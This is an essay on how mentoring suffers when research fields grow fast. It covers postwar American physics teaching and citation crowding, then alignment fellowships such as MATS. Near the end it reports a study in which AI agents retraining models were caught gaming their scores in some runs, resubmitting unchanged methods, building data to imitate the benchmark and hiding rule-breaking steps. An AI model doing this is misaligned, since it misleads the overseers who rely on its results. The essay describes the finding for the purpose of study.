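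The formula needs the total number of people, so annual doctorates can't be used directly. Between 1950 and 1963, the number of American scientists and engineers with doctorates rose from 45,000 to 106,000, or about 7 percent a year. If a new PhD needed four years before supervising anyone, $D$ was only about 0.3. Physics grew faster, but the bigger problem is that many of these potential mentors were not in universities. In 1953, for the first time, more new physics PhDs went into industry than into academic jobs, as Kaiser (2020) explained in an MIT lecture. The count also excluded students, who did not yet have doctorates. A field can therefore appear to have enough experienced people while its classrooms are overcrowded.

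In the 1930s, Robert Oppenheimer taught quantum mechanics at Berkeley to about two dozen students at a time. By the mid-1950s, according to Kaiser's *Quantum Legacies* (2020), first-year graduate courses on the subject typically had 40 to 60 students, and those at MIT and Berkeley had more than a hundred, a size that Berkeley's head of department called a disgrace.

Course content changed too. Oppenheimer spent nearly a fifth of his 1939 lectures on what quantum mechanics means before showing students how to calculate with it. Examiners at Caltech asked doctoral students to discuss the nature of observation in the theory. A student who prepared for such questions in 1953 complained that his work on paradoxes "was of no use in the exam", which consisted of standard calculations. Written exams at Stanford, Chicago, Columbia and elsewhere changed in the same way.

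Two quantum mechanics textbooks by former members of Oppenheimer's group show the choice teachers had. David Bohm's, published in 1951, opens with several chapters on concepts and doesn't reach the Schrödinger equation, the theory's central equation, until page 191. Leonard Schiff's, published in 1949, introduces the equation on page 21 and has a much-admired set of problems. Reviewers praised both, but Schiff's became the standard text for large classes. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Bohm's book, because Bohm lost his post within months of publishing it, while Schiff became head of department at Stanford and edited the series that included his own book.

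Large numbers of students also affected the research that physicists could do. In the early 1950s Berkeley let a young theorist go, although the head of department considered his research and teaching more than adequate. The theorist worked on difficult points in quantum field theory, which the head thought might prove important but couldn't readily supply thesis topics. The department had more than 200 graduate students and wanted someone "more useful to us". It had recently rushed another physicist's promotion, largely because he was good at finding problems for students. Liebig and Delbrück had needed problems that beginners could solve in order to build up their fields, and at Berkeley this need had become a reason to reject a line of research.

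### Small classes and large ones

To find out whether class size mattered, Kaiser compared first-year graduate courses on quantum mechanics from the same period. He collected lecture notes, most of them unpublished, and worked out what share of each course dealt with interpretation. Where no enrolment records survived, he estimated class size from the number of doctorates the department awarded four and five years later. His estimates matched the actual numbers wherever he could check them.

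Classes three times as large spent about one-fifth as much of their time on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. At Duke in 1950, Lothar Nordheim taught a dozen students and spent two lectures on the double-slit experiment, a standard illustration of how electrons behave like both waves and particles. Freeman Dyson, whose class at Cornell was nearly three times as large, told his students that he would not follow the textbook closely because it had too much philosophy.

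The exact ratio is uncertain. Kaiser names only about nine courses, and he told his lecture audience to take the numbers with "grains of salt". The teachers also differed in ways other than class size. Enrico Fermi, Hans Bethe and Richard Feynman were all unusually good at calculating and might have skipped the philosophy even in a class of five.

Textbooks published after the number of physics doctorates began to fall strengthen the argument. Doctorates peaked in 1971 and had dropped by 47 percent by 1980. Kaiser and his assistants classified all 6,261 problems in the 33 quantum mechanics textbooks that American physicists published for first-year graduate students between 1949 and 1979. Only about a tenth of the problems required an explanation in words, but the share was far higher in some books from the mid-1970s, including one from 1976 in which it was more than half.

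Stanford's department followed the same course. In the early 1950s it admitted ten to twelve graduate students a year, and the faculty kept detailed notes on how each one performed in the oral examination. They stopped keeping these notes as the intake rose towards its peak of 37 in 1969. In 1972 only 16 students entered, and that September short-answer or essay questions made up 40 percent of the department's main examination, nearly twice the earlier proportion. Kaiser said in his lecture that Stanford relied on a true-false examination for almost twenty years, but in his book he wrote only that the faculty "flirted" with the idea.

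Other countries fit the pattern fairly well. Physics enrolments also surged in Britain and the Soviet Union, and textbooks there had few discussion problems until enrolments fell. France, West Germany and Austria had no such surge, and their textbooks kept long chapters on interpretation.

### Other reasons for the change

Several historians say the war caused the turn to calculation. Peter Galison, in *Physics between War and Peace*, argues that the war affected every aspect of postwar physics. He and Sam Schweber found physicists who had little patience for philosophical questions after working on the radar and atomic bomb projects. Kaiser accepts that this happened, but points out that Nordheim had been a section chief at Oak Ridge, where the bomb project separated uranium, and still taught interpretation to his small class.

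Kaiser found no link between graduates' jobs and the kind of quantum mechanics course they had taken. This is some evidence against the idea that employers shaped the courses, though electronics companies have little use for the philosophy of measurement. Paul Forman blamed military money instead. Defence-related agencies provided 96 percent of federal funds for basic physics research at universities in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954. Kaiser thinks the money mattered, but that it affected ideas partly by paying for huge classes.

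He is less convincing on whether the subject had simply matured. He rightly says that nobody had settled the old questions by the 1950s, but physicists had also found many more uses for the theory, and teachers had to make room for them in a fixed number of lectures. The revival of discussion questions in the 1970s coincided with new experimental interest in Bell's theorem, which gave teachers a reason to return to interpretation regardless of class size.

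Class size still seems to be a real part of the explanation. Discussion is hard to organise and mark for a hundred students, and calculations are easier to mark. Class size also accounts for differences between departments in the same years, which the war, military funding and the progress of physics don't easily explain. It fits what happened to Bohr's philosophy too, since he had passed it on mostly in person.

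None of this made the students less able. Some problems in later editions of Schiff's book would have stumped leading physicists ten or twenty years earlier. For many students, the worst consequence was that the jobs ran out. In 1971, 1,053 people registered with the American Institute of Physics' placement service for 53 jobs. According to Optica, the collapse surprised students whom recruiters had promised well-paid work.

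### Machine learning since 2012

Machine learning, in which computers learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, began to expand rapidly after a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions to NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, or about 18 percent a year. If the number of researchers grew at the same rate and each needed four years in the field before mentoring, there would be about nine newcomers for every ten potential mentors.

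That is a rough guess, because one researcher can submit several papers and one paper can have twenty authors. The conference had to recruit reviewers more widely and had more first-time area chairs, the people who oversee the reviewers. This suggests that experienced judges were scarce, but it is weak evidence about supervision, since a first-time area chair may have had an excellent mentor and an experienced one may neglect students to keep up with reviewing.

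Older evidence from computer science as a whole is more encouraging. Wu and colleagues found that a much smaller share of newcomers started out without an established co-author in 2009 than in 1960, even though the field had grown far larger. So growth doesn't have to leave newcomers on their own. But these figures predate the expansion of machine learning, and established co-authors don't always teach the newcomers they publish with.

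### Crowding without bad training

Growth can also narrow a field even when all its members are well trained. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argue that when too many papers appear at once, readers can't consider each new idea on its merits, so they fit it into what they already know. Authors respond by tying their work to famous papers. New ideas also compete so much for attention that none gets enough to spread.

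The table shows how the share of citations changed as electrical and electronic engineering, the largest subject in the data, grew.

| Papers published per year | Top 0.1% of papers | Top 1% | Least-cited half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | Just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | Just over 20% |

Across all subjects, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.74 in fields with 100,000 papers a year, compared with 0.25 in fields with 1,000. About 13 percent of new papers in the larger fields disrupted earlier research more than they built on it, compared with about 49 percent in the smaller fields.

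Larger citation counts alone probably explain some of the stability in rankings. If two papers attract an average of 12 and 10 citations a year, the second will get more citations than the first by chance in about three years out of ten. If they attract 1,200 and 1,000, this will almost never happen. Random changes in rank are therefore less common in large fields, even if readers behave no differently. The decline in disruptive papers is harder to explain this way. Chu and Evans acknowledge they can't rule out other causes, such as fields settling on a good set of ideas as they mature.

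Poor training could produce the same pattern, if people who train in a crowded field never learn to look beyond its famous papers. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, tested this on authors in electrical engineering. When the field became ten times larger, the same author's chance of citing a paper in the top 0.1 percent rose by about two percentage points. The field's current size had 16 to 30 times as large an effect as its size when the author started. So even people who had trained in a small field changed their habits, which supports crowding over training as the explanation for what researchers cite. But field size at entry is only a crude proxy for the supervision someone received.

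Crowding can't explain the difference between the classes Kaiser compared, because Nordheim and Dyson taught in the same field at almost the same time. Crowding and a shortage of mentors may both be real, but they affect fields at different stages. A small field that doubles every year will run short of mentors long before it has too many papers to read, while researchers in a huge field that has stopped growing can have plenty of mentors and still keep returning to the same famous work.

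Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, may be an exception to Chu and Evans's finding. According to a blog post about their study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), new tools can still spread quickly through a large field if individual researchers or small laboratories can check that they work. New theories are harder to check and spread much less easily.

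### Stretching the supply of mentors

Short courses are the quickest way to train newcomers. The phage course taught beginners a technique in three weeks, though most of its students never became phage researchers. In a course that short, teachers can't guide students through the false starts of a long project, when a mentor's advice on choosing problems would matter most.

Standard problems let one teacher train many people, but American physics shows that they can teach calculation while leaving out interpretation. A Berkeley physicist who had learned from Schiff's book praised it for giving readers a working knowledge of quantum mechanics and for keeping him too busy for "pseudo-philosophical speculations". Edward Gerjuoy, another of Oppenheimer's former students, worried that readers would mistake checking algebra for understanding and never find out how deep the difficulties were. But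 he conceded that lectures on interpretation often left students baffled about what to write down. *Teaching Quantum Interpretations* (2014) proposes teaching the mathematics and the concepts together, using experiments that clearly contradict students' everyday assumptions. A large class can therefore still include some interpretation, though someone has to design the material.

Books and notes can carry more of a teacher's approach than problem sets do. A student transcribed Oppenheimer's 1939 lectures, with their long treatment of interpretation, and people were still asking Berkeley for copies in 1947. Feynman's introductory lectures sold more than 130,000 copies in six years. He had written them for first-year undergraduates, some of whom found them too hard, but more advanced students and even professors bought them to study alone. This gives some support to Servos's idea that a textbook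 with a strong personality can stand in for a teacher. But these buyers already knew a good deal of physics, and readers can't find out from a book that they have picked a bad research problem.

Students also teach one another. From 1929 to 1969, Caltech's doctoral students passed down notebooks recording how they had prepared for the oral exam and what the examiners had asked. The notebooks saved newcomers a lot of guesswork about how to pass. In the 1930s, passing meant thinking about the meaning of quantum mechanics, but by the 1950s students were advising one another to memorise and rehearse standard answers. Peer groups seem to teach whatever their field rewards, so they can't easily restore what its teachers have dropped.

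Adding junior mentors, like Liebig's assistants at Giessen, lets newcomers start teaching sooner. If they can start after two years instead of four, a field that grows by 25 percent a year has 0.56 newcomers per mentor instead of 1.44, and one that doubles every year has 3 instead of 15. But over twelve years, knowledge would then pass through six generations of teachers instead of three. If each generation passed on 90 percent of its teachers' judgement and added none of its own, 53 percent would remain after six generations, compared with 73 percent after three. Junior mentors are therefore better suited to teaching technique, which anyone can see whether a student has learned, than to teaching which problems deserve years of work.

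### Does looser supervision free newcomers?

Losing some of the founders' judgement could be good for a field if the founders were wrong. A mentor with fifteen students can't control what they all think, and protégés tend to have the most impact when they leave their mentor's topics. On this view, having more students per mentor weakens the founders' influence over what the field studies and makes room for new ideas.

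The case of American historians, whose numbers also rose rapidly in the 1960s and fell after the early 1970s, offers some support. Between 1958 and 1978, social history grew from 6.8 to 27.1 percent of history dissertations, while political history fell from 34.3 to 23.7 percent. The social movements of the 1960s presumably had a lot to do with this. But Kaiser suggests that departments with record numbers of students also welcomed social history as a nearly limitless source of new topics. He presents this as a question for further research, and he describes a shortage of topics rather than a lack of supervision.

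Physics also spread into more topics. The subject index of *Physics Abstracts*, a guide to the world's physics journals, divided nuclear physics into six parts in 1955 and 35 in 1965. Yet students in these specialties learned quantum mechanics from much the same problems, and fewer of them heard that physicists had disagreed about what it meant. The growing intake of students wasn't more varied either. According to Kaiser, women earned about a sixth of American undergraduate physics degrees in the 1930s, but only about 4 percent in the decades after the war.

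What replaces a mentor's attention probably matters more than how much of it students lose. Overstretched physics teachers had a ready supply of standard calculations to assign, so their students came to approach the theory in more similar ways. Historians had no equivalent, because each of their students had to write a dissertation that added something new about the past. A new field with few textbooks might resemble history at first, but as soon as someone writes a good set of problems, busy teachers will gladly use it.

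## Mentors, training programmes and research lineages in AI alignment

AI alignment is taking in newcomers quickly and has few experienced people to teach them. Most available counts of researchers are for the wider field of AI safety, which also covers security, misuse and public policy.

### Size and growth

The most detailed public count of AI safety workers dates from September 2025. Its compiler searched for organisations online, visited their websites and estimated how many full-time staff at each worked on safety. The total was about 620 people in technical research and 490 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from the same person's 2022 estimates of about 300 and 100. A curve fitted to the technical numbers since 2010 gives growth of 21 percent a year, and the doubling since 2022 implies about 26 percent.

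These totals are rough. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said the center had about 18 technical staff, compared with the 10 listed, and that many academics work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. But the list also counts Apart Research twice, first with 10 people and then with 40. The totals may also overstate growth, because small groups that closed years ago are harder to find than ones still running. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, guessed that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Even that would be several times the roughly 90 people in the 2025 count for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined.

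We can put the growth rate into the formula for mentor dilution. If a newcomer needs four years before mentoring others and nobody leaves, growth of 21 percent a year gives

$$D = (1 + 0.21)^4 - 1 \approx 1.1$$

newcomers per potential mentor. At 26 percent the figure is 1.5. If 10 percent of people leave each year, growth of 21 percent gives 2.3, but if nobody leaves and a fifth of entrants can mentor on arrival, it gives only 0.7. A field in which half the potential mentors take three trainees each can support 1.5, so alignment could be comfortably below its limit or well past it.

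Employers' reports suggest that the field has more junior researchers than its senior people can supervise. In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, the largest fellowship programme in AI safety. Technical organisations told him that a shortage of senior people who could supervise others was a major constraint. Even when they had money to hire, they turned away promising juniors and looked for people who needed little guidance. MATS chose whom to interview, and a training programme has an interest in reporting a shortage of talent. But this finding is awkward for MATS, since it implies that many of the people it trains will have trouble finding jobs.

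The formula also leaves out much of the work that mentors do. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in AI safety in 2026, about twice the whole workforce in the 2025 count. If half of them found jobs in the field, the field would roughly double in a year. More likely, the count is too low, some people do several fellowships, and many fellows leave. Fellows who leave still take up mentors' time, so a field can run short of mentors even while its permanent workforce grows slowly.

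### How MATS kept its ratio down

MATS pairs newcomers with researchers for 10 to 12 weeks of full-time work, mostly in Berkeley and London. In the winter of 2023–24, it had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, or about three fellows per mentor. In *Summer 2026*, MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 per mentor. If the programme's growth had diluted mentoring, the number of fellows per mentor should have risen.

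The ratio fell because MATS recruited mentors faster than it admitted fellows. Ryan Kidd, its co-executive director, had put the acceptance rate at about 15 percent in an earlier comment. By summer 2026 it was 5.7 percent, according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, MATS's unsigned analysis of its admissions data. Of 2,203 applicants, 804 went on to apply to particular mentors, after a language model had screened and graded their materials. Mentors ranked 189 of these, and 126 received offers. When American physics departments ran short of teachers after the war, they let their classes grow. MATS turns applicants away instead, so its shortage of mentors shows up in rejections rather than crowded supervision.

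The number of mentors is a poor measure of how much time they give. The mentors are unpaid volunteers, and Kidd told Thomas-Walters that strong ones seem much rarer than strong fellows. In 2025, MATS promised each fellow at least one hour a week with a mentor, plus messages in between and regular meetings with a research manager. It added a third yearly cohort in autumn 2026, which will also need mentors.

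Most of the other programmes are smaller. Thomas-Walters reports 30 places per cohort for ARENA, which teaches technical skills, and 12 to 16 for LASR Labs in London. Anthropic runs its own fellowship, and its fellows have done some well-known work. In one project, they found that a model trained on number sequences from another model can pick up that model's preference for owls, though the numbers have nothing to do with owls. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same base model. The result suggests that a short fellowship can produce original research, at least when the fellows are very good and have a company's resources.

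### What happens to the fellows

MATS says 75 percent of people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. A year earlier, it put the figure at 80 percent for those who had finished before 2025. It counted more than 200 alumni at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and other organisations, and said 10 percent had co-founded an organisation. These figures don't show how many alumni now train others, which would be the most useful number for predicting future shortages. Some have become mentors, including Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

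In late 2025, 123 alumni answered a MATS survey about what had helped them. Thirty-two named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skill was the most common single answer, so the accompanying summary's claim that connections and credentials mattered more is true only if the other three answers are added together. Mentors in alignment seem to do a good deal to help their pupils find positions as well as teach them, like Liebig, who recommended his pupils for chairs abroad. The respondents had chosen to reply and were probably more successful than average.

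None of this evidence shows what the programmes caused. Thomas-Walters checked 17 of them and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Only two gave a response rate for the surveys behind their claims. In an earlier MATS survey, 30 percent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that motivated might well have entered the field anyway. Zuckerman's figures for Nobel laureates have the same weakness.

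Kidd replied that MATS aims mainly to get people into the field faster, so a fellow who would have entered it eventually can still count as a success. He pointed to alumni who reported publishing months earlier than they otherwise would have. Speeding up entry is a reasonable goal, but self-reports are weak evidence of whether MATS achieves it, because participants can't easily tell how quickly they would have found another route.

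Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who just got into a programme with people who just missed. Application scores are only a rough guide to ability, so the two groups should be similar near the cutoff. MATS already has candidates for this comparison, because in summer 2026 it put 63 people on a waiting list after mentors had ranked them. If 80 percent of the 126 people with offers were working in the field eighteen months later, against 60 percent of those on the waiting list, a comparison of this size would detect the difference about four times in five. It would detect a gap of 80 to 70 percent only about three times in ten, so the programmes would need to pool their data to find smaller effects. Even a clear gap would partly reflect the mentors' ranking, because the people with offers had ranked higher.

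### The early lineages and their successors

The founders of AI alignment came from several places and disagreed about the main problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. Paul Christiano looked for ways to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley studied how a system might learn what people want by watching them. Russell's group, with its professors and doctoral students, most resembles an ordinary university lineage.

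Agent foundations, the oldest agenda, had only eight full-time researchers at active organisations in the 2025 count, about 1 percent of technical staff. MIRI had stopped its technical research the year before. The founders' worries spread further than their methods. In a January 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd was still discussing the risk that training might produce a system with hidden goals of its own, an idea he associated with Evan Hubinger. The reverse happened in Copenhagen, where Bohr's visitors took home the mathematics but mostly not the philosophy.

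A family tree of the field would be hard to draw. In a dataset of 647 people who had done at least one of nine fellowships, 21.5 percent had done at least one other, so many newcomers have several mentors. Some mentors learned mainly from online discussion. Overlapping lines would make each founder's share of the tree hard to interpret, as they do in mathematics.

Where mentors work may now matter more than who trained them. In the 2025 count, about 15 percent of technical staff worked at the four large AI companies, 21 percent in university groups and 8 percent at the AI Security Institute. Most of the rest worked at non-profits and start-ups. The company share is probably too low, because the count included only 40 people at Anthropic. MATS's mentors come from the same mix of organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, ARC and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies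 how to use untrusted AI systems safely.

People also move between these employers. Jan Leike led an alignment team at OpenAI and now helps lead one at Anthropic. A mentor who changes companies can take a research agenda along, much as postdoctoral physicists took Feynman diagrams to new universities, but the old company keeps the models and the unpublished results.

### Do trainees copy their mentors?

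Fellows have good reasons to work on their mentors' problems. At MATS they apply to a particular mentor's research stream, and the mentor decides whom to accept. Employers reward the same behaviour. Teichman found that technical organisations mostly wanted "Iterators", people who can quickly run experiments on an established agenda. He added that training people who set new agendas might be worth more to the field.

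In 2022, Adam Shimi ran a programme called Refine at Conjecture, an alignment company in London. He thought the alignment problem was so poorly understood that researchers needed to attack it in many different ways, so Refine looked for unusual thinkers and helped them develop their own ideas without assigning them mentors. According to Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, newcomers wrongly believed that they had to master mathematics, philosophy and machine learning before they started. Those who started alone got almost no feedback because they didn't know any researchers.

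The Refine programme mostly failed by its own standard. *What I Learned Running Refine* (Shimi, 2022) reported on all five members of the first group. Two were pursuing their own research, but it was not radically different from existing approaches. A third was still working out an idea, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth did not feel ready. Another researcher thought it too harsh to expect radically different research, since variations on existing approaches are the usual result even when everything goes well. He agreed with Shimi that the programme had been far too short.

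Refine is weak evidence against independence, because it had five participants and ran for months, while Hutchinson gave his students years. It suggests that removing the mentor does not by itself produce a new agenda. People have kept trying to develop new agendas, and in 2026 AFFINE held a retreat where participants taught one another and looked for new ways to frame the alignment problem, with mentors available for advice.

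Copying is also useful because shared problems and measures make results comparable, as they did for phage researchers. Alignment researchers increasingly share public benchmarks, which are standard tests for particular failures such as deception or flattering the user. These tests let newcomers contribute without first persuading others that the problem is worth studying. But researchers can easily neglect a failure that no benchmark measures, as the phage group risked doing with lysogeny.

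A field can stay diverse even if every trainee copies a mentor, provided the mentors differ. MATS relies on this. Kidd compares the programme to an index fund that holds many research bets, including a few long shots. Some alumni have started their own research agendas. Jesse Hoogland, who co-founded Timaeus to study how neural networks develop during training, said that work would probably have started without MATS, but more than a year later.

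Training programmes can only cover research that mentors are willing to supervise. If most strong mentors work at a few companies or depend on the same funder, a hundred research streams could still share the same blind spots. Research on what happens after eminent biologists die suggests that outsiders may keep away from a subject even when nobody excludes them. Similarly, fellows can end up avoiding an unfashionable idea without being told to if no mentor offers it and no employer is hiring for it.

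### How field-builders have used history

Some funders of AI alignment looked at older fields before they expanded this one. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) investigated, in varying depth, fields that philanthropists had tried to enlarge, including bioethics, geriatrics, environmentalism, animal advocacy and the conservative legal movement. He concluded in a summary for Open Philanthropy that most of the obvious methods have been tried and often work. For academic research, these methods include fellowships, courses, conferences and professorships.

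Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has become a major supporter of alignment training, including MATS. It probably provides more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the mentors from that of the money, as with the Rockefeller Foundation's support for Bohr and Delbrück.

As well as successes, Muehlhauser studied cryonics (freezing people who have died in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology, neither of which became a large research field. But several of his cases are political movements, which can succeed by winning elections or lawsuits without making any discoveries. His conclusion supports the idea that funding fellowships and courses can enlarge a field, but it is much less useful for deciding what mentors should teach or how fast to admit people.

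### How well the older cases fit

Alignment researchers agree less about their problem than most of the older groups did. Kidd says researchers seriously disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers, has been good or bad for safety. Hutchinson's ecology students at Yale are the closest match, because they shared an outlook but not a programme. The phage group is the least similar, since Delbrück got its members to agree even on which bacterium to use. Alignment researchers who work on benchmarks are the exception and resemble the phage group quite closely.

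The technical side of alignment is fairly easy to teach. A beginner can train a small, openly available model in an afternoon and test whether its behaviour has changed. In this respect the field is most like Giessen, with its glass bulbs, and least like Copenhagen, whose visitors arrived already trained. But the employers Teichman interviewed found it much harder to teach "research taste", by which they meant knowing which directions are promising, how large a project to attempt and what to do first. Servos thought this was mainly what masters pass on. Teichman reported that three-month projects are often too short even to show whether someone can work independently.

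None of the four cases closely resembles training inside companies. Cold Spring Harbor comes closest because it was a laboratory outside the universities, and people with jobs elsewhere came there to learn. Yale is the least similar because Hutchinson trained people mainly through doctorates. Companies have expertise that academics lack. According to Teichman, nobody outside them can properly study how to build a safety measure into a product without making the product worse at other things. Companies are also rivals, and Collins found that competing laser laboratories hardly helped one another. Programmes like MATS partly overcome these barriers by persuading company staff to mentor outsiders, who can then publish and work elsewhere.

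The apprenticeship is short, guaranteeing a fellow only about ten hours with a mentor over ten weeks. The first phage course is the best comparison because it also brought in people from other subjects, though it included far more teaching in its three weeks. Giessen is the worst comparison, since Liebig met his advanced students every morning for a year or more to hear what each had done. Some MATS fellows stay on for six months or longer, and Kidd has proposed a residency of one or two years, which would be closer to a stay with Bohr.

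Much of this haste comes from the belief that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, may arrive soon. In January 2026 Kidd took 2033 as a reasonable central guess, with perhaps a 20 percent chance by 2028. If it arrives in 2033, a fellow who started in 2026 and needed four years before mentoring would have three years left to train others. Kidd speaks of a "wartime mentality" and has resisted choosing fellows at random for a trial, partly because it might waste top mentors' time. Following up applicants MATS has already rejected would avoid that problem.

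American physics after Sputnik is the closest historical match for the urgency in AI alignment. Yale, with about one new doctorate a year, is the least similar case. Physics expanded on the basis of a misleading comparison and ended up with too few jobs. This doesn't mean the forecasts about AI are wrong, but a programme that expands because of a forecast should periodically check whether its graduates are finding work.

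### AI systems as researchers

AI systems may do much of alignment research themselves, a possibility with no real parallel in the older fields. Leike has argued for building an AI system just good enough to speed up alignment research. Kidd says this approach, which he describes as getting AIs to do your homework, now receives most of the field's money and staff. Critics reply that any system capable enough to help would already be dangerous.

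In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well current AI systems can fix ten known alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to requests designed to get around safety rules. For each failure, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small model, trained it for about half an hour and received a score. It could see the other agents' code and results before trying again.

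The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. On each benchmark,

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{original score}}.$$

Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores using a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closed 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 0, although its ordinary average would be 40 percent. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The leading method for each of the ten failures improved results on a further benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for testing on larger models worked on those too.

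For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average.

The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' winner was also the best of about 150 attempts, compared with about four human ideas per failure. If 150 equally good methods each received a slightly noisy score, the highest score would be more than 2.5 standard deviations above their true quality by luck alone. Two of the three researchers were also at Anthropic, whose model they were testing.

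In the same experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The human ideas did not improve the results. However, people had already done much of a mentor's work by deciding which failures mattered, choosing the benchmarks and setting the rules, so the result does not show that the agents no longer need a mentor. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether an AI system can find an important problem that nobody has defined yet.

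Monitoring also caught the agents cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs. Some resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others built training data to imitate the benchmark or hid a step that broke the rules. Another AI system did much of the checking, but someone with experience still has to decide what counts as cheating.

Giessen is the closest historical parallel, because Liebig also found a way to produce reliable results cheaply and in large numbers. Copenhagen is the least similar, since its work depended on long arguments about what the problem was. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150. Liebig's apparatus made beginners more useful, but cheap agents may make them less useful by taking over well-defined projects that a beginner could finish in a few months.

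The organisations Teichman interviewed expect to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more who can judge which research is worth doing. They also found that experienced engineers get more out of AI tools, because they notice badly designed code that juniors often accept. Giessen's students began with routine analyses, and some of them went on to run laboratories. If AI systems take over the routine work in alignment, the field will need another way to give newcomers the experience to become mentors.
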